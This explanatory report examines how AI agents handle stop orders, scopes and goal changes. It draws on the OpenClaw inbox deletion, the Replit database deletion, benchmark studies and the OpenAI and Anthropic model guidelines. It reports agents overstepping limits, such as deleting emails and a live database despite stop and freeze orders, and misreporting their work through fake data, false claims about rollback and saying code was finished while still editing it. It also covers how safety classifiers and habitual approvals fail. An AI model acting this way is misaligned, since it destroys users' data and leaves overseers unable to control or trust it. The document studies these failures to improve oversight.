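Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, she then asked it what it would archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

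Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent ran commands throughout. It had labelled one of them a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February outside its keep list. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed all the processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). If the commands worked as labelled, the emails went to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

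### How the instruction to wait probably disappeared

Yue blamed *context compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window has to hold the user's requests, the agent's replies and everything its tools return, so an agent reading a large inbox fills it quickly. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working, but the agent loses any details the summary leaves out. A summary of a huge inbox can easily omit a seven-word condition, and the agent has no way to detect the omission.

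VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, explains in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that compaction leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens of the conversation intact and that the software reloads certain files from disk. Yue had given her condition only in the chat, so nothing protected it once it was no longer recent.

As a safeguard, OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes before compaction begins. With a window of 200,000 tokens, a default reserve of 20,000 and a margin of 4,000, the reminder comes at 176,000 tokens. But if the next tool result is longer than 24,000 tokens, the conversation can overflow before the agent has saved anything. At 500 tokens per email, about 50 emails would be enough to cause this. VelvetShark recommends a reserve of 40,000 tokens, which would raise the threshold to about 90 emails.

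Yue admitted that weeks of successful testing had given her false confidence. Her test inbox was too small to fill the agent's context window, so she could not see what would happen when the window filled. An agent's trial run has to be about as long as the real job to catch this kind of fault.

Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. When someone suggested that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one. VelvetShark also mentions several compaction bugs that the developers fixed in late February, and advises users to run version 2026.2.23 or later. That version number matches the date of Yue's post, so these bugs may have contributed.

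When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). Her explanation could still be right. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, so the agent could have looked the instruction up, or it may have just agreed with what her question implied.

Compaction does not explain why the stop messages failed, because they were among the most recent in the conversation. The screenshot fits two explanations: the software held the messages back until the agent had finished a series of commands, or the model received them and carried on. According to 3DTested, some commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because it contained an extra word. Few people would remember the exact wording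 while watching their emails disappear.

### The database

Replit offers a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language, known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, started using it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts day by day. On 12 July he praised the service. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up faults with fake data and reports. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the live data.

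Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which forbids changes to a program and its live systems. The deleted database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The agent had run destructive commands after its queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because Replit used one database for development and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

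When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, run commands without permission and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had destroyed months of work, although SaaStr describes only nine days of work with the agent. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he found that restoring it worked. Replit's introductory guide had already explained that a rollback reverses database changes, as The Stack points out.

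These replies are poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data. The model produced the word "panicked" when someone asked it to explain itself, and it was wrong about the rollback at around the same time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. It is less clear how often Lemkin had warned the agent. SaaStr writes that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze, but The Register reports his remark about the eleven warnings alongside a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people.

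Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later, in their first exchange of the day.

Replit soon announced several changes:

- It separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to development by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta version.
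- It improved its system for restoring earlier versions.
- It gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, so that it could tell users how to restore their data.
- It promised a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but not change it.

The separate database is probably the most valuable of these, because it protects live data even when the agent disregards its instructions. The planning mode is useful when someone wants no changes at all, and other companies have added similar modes, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The mode also doesn't help a user who wants the agent to change one part of a program and leave the rest alone, because it blocks all changes.

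### Three different failures

Yue's instruction to wait had apparently been lost from the agent's working memory. Her stop messages had no effect, whether or not the model received them. Lemkin's agent seems to have had his freeze instruction and disregarded it, although compaction may have contributed there too after more than 100 hours of work. Repeating an instruction would help if the agent has lost it, but does little if the agent still has it and acts against it.

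Both users' goals were unchanged, as Yue still wanted suggestions and Lemkin still wanted the freeze. Both were also reachable. Yue was writing to the agent while it deleted her emails. Lemkin used his agent every day, though one of his posts suggests he discovered the loss when he came back to work. Neither agent asked before deleting anything, though both could have. A specifier can be available and still be unable to prevent a deletion if the agent doesn't ask and nothing forces it to stop.

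We can learn little from these incidents about how often agents pursue goals that their users have dropped. Someone whose agent finishes an unwanted report loses some money but has nothing dramatic to post online, so such cases could be common without getting much attention. Xu and Wu's trials with outdated instruction files are better evidence of this problem.

### How often agents exceed their authority

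Many other users have caught an agent doing something they hadn't authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases and develops them into 286 test tasks. In one, the user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, but the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The tests leave the forbidden actions technically possible, and a simulated user answers whenever the agent asks.

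Four models each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The agents also took a forbidden action in 19.1% of the tasks they completed, about the same as the overall rate.

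Each run had a limit of five minutes, so compaction is unlikely to explain many of these failures. The agents usually still had the instruction in context when they overstepped, as Replit's agent seems to have. Higher stakes didn't reliably make them more careful. On matched tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures led them to overstep more often than malicious instructions planted in the task did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

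Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of work. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may also have been more careful in general in the runs where they asked. Even if asking caused the whole difference and every agent did it, agents would still overstep in about one run in seven.

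Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong, so 19.2% is not the rate in everyday use. They also checked only for forbidden actions specified in advance, so they may have missed others.

### When an agent says that it has finished

A person who tells an agent to stop will usually check its reply to see whether it has. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the reply. A simulated user asked coding agents to tidy 60 small, clean programs, repeating the request ten times in a row for each program without saying what to change. Across five models and 3,000 turns, the agents left the code alone in only 454 turns.

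Sometimes an agent wrote that the code needed no further changes but edited it in the same turn. On the simpler programs, GPT-5.5 made edits in 4% of the turns in which it wrote this, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 36%. On programs that students had written as coursework, the figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was 71.7%. Opus was the first to stop editing the simpler programs, after about three turns on average, but when the requests continued, its later edits added up to 6.7 times the size of the original code.

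The user kept asking these agents for more, so they were not defying an order to stop. The percentages may also be too high. Jiang and colleagues searched for refusals with a list of phrases. The search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent had edited the code in roughly 170 of them. They count those 170 turns as false alarms when assessing the search, but as contradictions when assessing the agents. A reply such as "the code is already clean, so I only renamed one variable" could trigger the search without contradicting the edit. Still, a specifier who needs to know whether an agent has stopped should check whether the files are still changing.

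### What a working stop needs

The first requirement is to keep important limits outside the model's working memory. VelvetShark advises users to put lasting rules in files that OpenClaw reloads. After the deletions, Yue's agent saved a rule in one such file, MEMORY.md, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Saving a rule this way protects it from compaction, but OpenClaw by default cuts off files longer than 20,000 characters, and the helper agents it starts don't load MEMORY.md. An agent can also read a rule and not follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) finds that compliance with instructions in such files differs sharply from one instruction to the next, so an agent that follows most of its rules may still break an important one.

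Limiting an agent's permissions is safer than giving it a written rule. As VelvetShark puts it, "Prompts aren't enforcement." An agent that is only supposed to suggest deletions needs only read access to the emails. If Yue had limited her agent to that, it could have forgotten her instruction without deleting anything.

The second requirement is that the surrounding software must be able to stop the agent. AI companies write rules telling their models to respect stop requests, but those rules can't help if a request is waiting in a queue or the model disregards it. Without relying on the model, a stop button on the phone should block new commands, end the running processes, including any helper agents, and cut off access to the user's accounts. It should then report what is still running. If the current step is dangerous to interrupt, the software may need to finish or reverse it first. The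 user should try the button on a harmless task before depending on it.

Even a stop button that works perfectly helps only after someone notices the problem. An agent that deleted one email a second would delete 180 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. If the agent needed fresh approval after a set number of deletions, perhaps ten, the loss would be limited however slowly the person reacted.

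The third requirement is a backup that the agent cannot delete and that the person can restore without its help. Lemkin had a usable backup but nearly gave up on it because he believed the agent when it said the backup wouldn't work. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that include connected databases as well as code. Restoring a snapshot also discards any good work done since it was taken, so an agent that makes many changes needs frequent snapshots. A backup cannot undo sending an email or posting code to a forum once someone has read or copied it, so the software has to block such actions until the person approves them.

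## How people and Claude Code interrupt each other in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code published in February, is a better source on how people and agents work together day to day than news stories about deleted inboxes. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow whole sessions and record when the agent stopped and whether the user made it stop.

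The study's basic unit is the *turn*, which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was and why each turn had stopped. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

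### Turn lengths

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with product improvements.

Other data show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on one vendor's data from spring 2026, reports a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. A long turn doesn't always involve a lot of work, though. One of Jellyfish's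 agents ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic's figures on turns cover only interactive sessions, where a person and the agent exchange messages. They exclude jobs that a script starts and nobody watches, so they provide the least evidence about the long, unattended work for which a channel might matter most.

### Who stops the work, and why

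Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Yet the experienced users also let it run without any manual approval more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic suggests that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session.

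Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
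| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change requirements mid-task | 5% |

Only about half of Claude Code's stops were about what the person wanted (35% offered a choice and 13% clarified a request). When it stopped for a password or a test result, the goal may already have been clear. The reasons listed for people's interruptions add up to 68%, so nearly a third had some other cause.

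A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this. When asked why they intervened while an agent was working, developers most often said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers therefore seem to intervene mostly to keep the agent on the task, and much less to prevent disasters.

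### What the 5% shows

The 5% in the last row of the table is a share of interruptions, so it doesn't show that goals rarely become outdated. Its meaning also depends on how long the agent had been working.

If people interrupt 5 to 9% of turns, and 5% of those interruptions change the requirements, then roughly one turn in 220 to 400 brings a change in requirements. If the average turn lasts two minutes, which is longer than the median because a few turns are very long, there is one change in every 7 to 13 hours of the agent's work, far more often than the once in 100 hours assumed in earlier examples. At one change every 10 hours, an eight-hour task would have about a 55% chance of at least one.

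This estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't give the average turn length in the article, and people watching an agent may change their minds more readily than people who have gone home. Many changes are also small. Still, the low percentage is compatible with people changing their goals often over a working day.

The 5% also excludes changes that people make between turns. When the agent will finish in less than a minute, letting it finish and then typing a new request is easier than interrupting. Baumann and colleagues had a language model classify whole sessions. It labelled the user a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Neither study can count goals that became outdated without anyone telling the agent.

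### Questions on hard tasks

According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by Cosmic, a company that sells AI agents, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

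Neither number appears in the text of Anthropic's article. Both are second-hand, though they may come from the article's chart and are consistent with its statement that questions outnumber interruptions on hard tasks. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the count.

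Baumann and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 3.5 to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers in their data are early adopters working in public, and the two studies probably count questions differently. Anthropic's list of stops includes items such as requests for credentials and test results. So the claim that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it may not hold outside Anthropic's own figures.

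More importantly, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. They did so once the turn had ended, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. People evidently do most of their correcting between turns. This works well when a turn takes 20 seconds, because a misunderstanding wastes almost no time. An agent that worked for a day before anyone looked would give the user one chance to correct it instead of hundreds.

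### Better results with less contact

The study's best evidence that Claude Code doesn't need much contact with its users comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Better models probably explain much of both changes, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. The figures therefore don't show that the same agent would do as well with less help. The article also doesn't give the original success rate, and the average number of interventions appears to cover all sessions, including easy ones. An average of 3.3 interventions per session is still a lot of contact. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that more than half of the 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed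 said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about 10 actions per prompt. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

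Claude Code took about 12 actions on average after a prompt from an expert in the subject and about five after one from a novice. Sessions run by users with at least intermediate expertise ended in success, confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, 28 to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's.

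This suggests that someone who can say precisely what is needed doesn't have to say it as often, and that their knowledge is especially useful when the work goes wrong. However, Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

### What an interruption does to the person

Usage data don't show how an agent's question affects someone who is busy with other work, so older experiments on office work are more useful here. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people act as a human resources manager and answer sets of 12 emails. During some sets, about every two minutes, a "supervisor" asked them a simple question by telephone or instant message.

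The interrupted people finished the emails faster, in just over 20 minutes compared with 23, not counting time spent on the interruptions. They made no more mistakes, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they also reported more frustration, effort and time pressure. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

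A company that measured only output would therefore miss much of the burden that an agent's questions put on people. Whether the supervisor asked about human resources or about hot dogs for the company party also made no significant difference to speed or stress, so an agent can't assume that its question is harmless because it concerns the project the person is already working on. The experiment lasted only about an hour and a half, and the questions were easy. A question about a database design that someone last considered days earlier would presumably be harder to answer and to recover from.

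The timing of an interruption also affects how much it annoys people. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) asked 16 people to edit documents, summarise video clips and search the web, and interrupted them with a full-screen news item. They predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be between two clearly separate steps, such as just after someone corrected a spelling mistake, and the worst would be in the middle of a step. People reported 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best ones.

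The timing had no significant effect on how long the work took, so the benefit was again to the person's mood. A researcher watched each participant's screen to choose when to interrupt. An agent usually can't see what the person who set its task is doing, but it can leave a question where they will find it at their next pause, instead of making their phone buzz.

### Approval out of habit

Many of the messages people get from agents are requests for permission, and people hardly read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic commissioned a test. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.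 The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. But independent evidence supports the general point. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This may be because some of them rely on agents more heavily, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

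The prompts are partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports and finds that prompts often show a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Some users turn approval off altogether to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

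Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review of actions or more safeguards. This weakens Anthropic's claim that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, though some clearly do monitor, since they interrupt more.

People pay attention when they have something worth reading. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the person who set the task can compare it with what they want. Some of these rejections may only be requests for small changes, but a channel between the person and the agent is meant to carry such corrections.

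### How products handle contact during a run

Until recently, Claude Code asked permission for every file it changed and every command it ran, which meant, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, sends each action to an automated classifier before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

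In the test with dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. Human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to just under 90%. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

A system like this is much better at recognising a dangerous action than a useless one. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task called for, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. Approving a plan helps with that, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the coding agent Devin as a product that asks for approval of the plan instead of each step. But the person approves the plan before the agent finds the gaps that appear only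 during the work.

For those, the specifier needs to be able to send a message without ending the run. Claude Code has a feature for this called real-time steering. A product that accepts messages during a run should make clear whether the agent will read them immediately or only after its current step. Waiting is fine for adding a detail, but someone who wants to prevent a deletion needs the separate stop button.

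Questions from the agent can wait similarly. The agent lists them as they arise, continues with work that doesn't depend on the answers, and lets the specifier answer them together at a convenient time. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) note in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* that putting off interruptions until a better moment can reduce their harm. Suppose an agent has four questions in an afternoon, each takes two minutes to answer, and the specifier needs five minutes to resume other work after each interruption. Answering them separately takes 28 minutes, and answering them together takes 13.

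The saving is worthwhile only if the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer. If it continues on a guess, it may build an hour's work on a wrong assumption to save the person who set the task five minutes. The agent can also add an irreversible action to the list, as long as it doesn't take that action until it gets an answer.

A list becomes harder to manage when an agent splits its task among subagents, helper agents that work in parallel. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code used subagents in 48% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents* that it is still exploring how users can understand and steer such work. At a minimum, the main agent should combine duplicate questions and pass each answer to every subagent that needs it. Otherwise the specifier may answer the same question several times, or correct one subagent while the others continue with the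 old instruction.

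## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Software can deliver a question or a correction, but the model still has to decide when to ask, how long to wait and whose messages to obey. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to make such decisions. For long tasks, OpenAI relies more on explicit limits, while Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment.

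OpenAI added a section on the scope of autonomy to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare such a scope to the scope of work that a consultant and client agree on. The details below come from the edition of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has updated the Spec at least three times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026, so particular rules may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

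### An agreement that runs out

OpenAI reasons that nobody can confirm every step of a long task, so an agent must sometimes act alone, within limits that it and the user both understand. The agent and the user need to agree on which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or getting access to data), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. A product can have these limits built in, or the agent can propose them for a particular job.

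A good scope gives the agent as little access as the job requires and resolves the most important uncertainties. OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because people who have to approve trivial actions may start approving everything. Most Claude Code users seem to do this.

Once they have agreed on a scope, the agent must keep to it, even if stepping outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Only the original user or developer (a person or company that builds a product on OpenAI's models) can approve a change. If the agent can't finish within the scope, or a wider one would give a much better result, it should tell the user and ask.

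OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record that software can check, and gives five fields as an example. It also gives an example of a scope, in which a user wants to book a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant proposes a budget of \$4,000 and undertakes to complete all the reservations within 24 hours. The record for that trip might look like this:

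| Field | Possible entry | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| allowed_tools | The user's saved travel account | Software blocks all other tools |
| latest_time | 9:00 on Tuesday, 24 hours after approval | A clock |
| max_cost | \$4,000 | A spending meter |
| tool_constraints | Only hotels near Canary Wharf | Software, if it can read the hotel's address |
| additional_details | The trip is for a client meeting, so ask if the meeting moves | Mostly the agent's judgment |

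The last field is free text, and it has to hold the purpose of the task and most of the conditions for pausing, because no other field covers them. These are the parts that matter most when circumstances change and that software is least able to enforce. OpenAI's sample proposal for the London trip doesn't list any events that should make the agent pause.

Still, a stored record has a big advantage over an instruction in a chat. If the platform checks each action against the record, the limits hold even when the model has lost the instruction, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's agent. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model.

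If the agent delegates part of the work, it must ensure that every sub-agent and third party works under the same scope and respects later changes, including an order to stop. The agent needs explicit authorisation to start sub-agents. It can pass a stop order to sub-agents it started, but it can't make a travel agency's booking system obey one, so it would have to be careful about handing over work it can't later stop.

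### What the timer does for a trip to London

Every scope must also include a *shutdown timer*. When the time is up, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope.

Suppose the user approves the London trip at 9:00 on Monday, the 24-hour limit serves as the timer, and the booking turns out to take three days. At 11:00 the agent buys nonrefundable flights for \$1,800. At noon the user leaves for somewhere without a signal and will return on Thursday. At 15:00 the client emails the user to cancel the meeting, but the agent has no permission to read the email. At 17:00 the agent pays \$300 for airport transfers. All the suitable hotels are full until Wednesday at 9:00, when one offers a nonrefundable room for \$900.

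The timer ran out on Tuesday, so the agent didn't take the room, and the user saved \$900. But the timer couldn't prevent the \$300 payment, which the agent made two hours after the cancellation, well within the agreed period. It also couldn't prevent the agent from buying the flights, because the user still wanted them at the time. Refundable tickets would have helped with the flights, and so would permission to read the calendar entry for the meeting, if the client's cancellation had updated it.

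If the client hadn't cancelled, the timer would have harmed the user. With the room at \$1,500 by the time they were back on Thursday, for example, the user would have had to pay \$600 more because the agent stopped, even though it had the money, the instructions and the right hotel.

The length of the timer therefore matters. At one change of goal per 100 hours, the rate in an earlier example, the user would still want the trip about 79% of the time when a 24-hour timer ran out, so most expiries would stop work needlessly. This does little harm if the user can renew the scope with one tap, but a lot if the user is away. If the agent learns in advance that the user will be on a trip without a signal, it could propose a longer limit that allows only refundable bookings after the first day.

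A timer is most useful when no message can get through. Hiroo Onoda's 1944 orders mentioned three years, or perhaps five. If they had been set to expire after five years unless his commander renewed them, he would have had no orders to follow by the end of 1949, whether or not he believed the leaflets.

Stopping partway can also do damage. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI tells the agent to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before it does anything irreversible. It can save a backup, try the operation in a dry run, and record what it has done and how to reverse it. In an OpenAI example close to Yue's case, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

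### Judgment instead of a clock

Anthropic, by contrast, says in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, because rules don't cover every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It also worries about what a model learns from a rule it doesn't understand. In its example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might come to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule to ask before every doubtful step could plausibly teach an agent, in a similar way, to ask in order to pass on the blame.

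Askell and colleagues write that Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. They also say that being unhelpful is never "trivially" safe, and they list checking in or asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the behaviours that would make Claude more annoying and less useful. Limiting this to simple tasks leaves room for more questions on hard ones, and Claude Code does ask more on hard tasks, according to Anthropic's usage data.

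They also want Claude to distinguish what a person asked for from what the person is trying to achieve. If Claude is fixing one bug and notices another, it should point out the second but not necessarily fix it. If it can't find a proper way to make a program pass its tests, it should tell the user rather than rig the code to pass. In both cases the user can then decide what to do about the problem.

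When a user doesn't reply, these principles suggest that the agent should continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, since sitting idle wastes time, but hold back from anything harmful and irreversible. Askell and colleagues say that Claude shouldn't cause severe or irreversible harm during an agentic task, even if someone asks it to.

On Wednesday morning, an agent that used its judgment about the hotel room would compare two risks. Let $p$ be the chance that the user no longer wants the trip, $L$ the loss if the agent books a room nobody needs, and $D$ the extra cost of waiting if the trip is still on. Pausing is better when

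$$p\,L>(1-p)\,D$$

At one change per 100 hours, $p$ is about 38% after 48 hours. Booking the \$900 room therefore loses \$343 on average and waiting loses \$371, which is nearly the same. If the hotel also offers a refundable room for \$950, booking that one is clearly better, because the expected extra cost is only about \$31. A sensible human assistant would book it, but an agent whose scope has expired isn't allowed to book even the refundable room.

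An overconfident estimate changes the comparison a lot but doesn't affect the clock. If the agent puts $p$ at 5%, it calculates a loss of \$45 from booking and \$570 from waiting, so it buys the non-refundable room.

Askell and colleagues write that, in general, clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. At least the second condition often applies when an agent decides whether to continue without the person who set the task, because agents in the benchmarks often failed to notice that they lacked information. So by Anthropic's reasoning, there is a good case for a fixed expiry on tasks where a mistake would be serious.

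The two approaches are closer than this suggests. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an agent should also use judgment within the agreed scope. It should avoid trivial questions, make a safe guess where it can and state its assumptions, and err towards caution if a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to judge cases that no instruction covers, while still accepting human oversight.

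The new edition also has a subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could spare people many questions, but it also creates a new way for a model to pursue a stale goal, because a remembered preference may be months out of date.

### When it is unclear whose word counts

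The 2025 Model Spec ranks messages by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then the developer's messages, then the user's. A later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. If the agent can't tell whether a new message replaces the old request, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. This default is reasonable because agents often drop the rest of a job when someone adds to it.

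This ordering works badly when several people share one level. Suppose two managers write to the same agent through the same chat, and one wants a product launched on Friday while the other wants to wait. Both are users, so the agent follows the later message, and the first manager can reverse that by writing again. An agent that notices the conflict should ask both managers about it before launching anything. Recording at the start who decides what would be better still, as the two analysts at SparrowCorp did when they agreed on one answer before giving it to the developers.

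The person who set the task may also have changed jobs. The agent then can't get their approval for a wider scope, and the work ends when the timer runs out unless the developer steps in. This is usually the right result, because a task that nobody owns probably shouldn't continue. A successor who wants the work finished can agree on a new scope, ideally after reading the old record. But the timer rule doesn't specify who has to confirm the new scope, so a colleague may renew the work out of habit and prolong a project that only the departed person understood.

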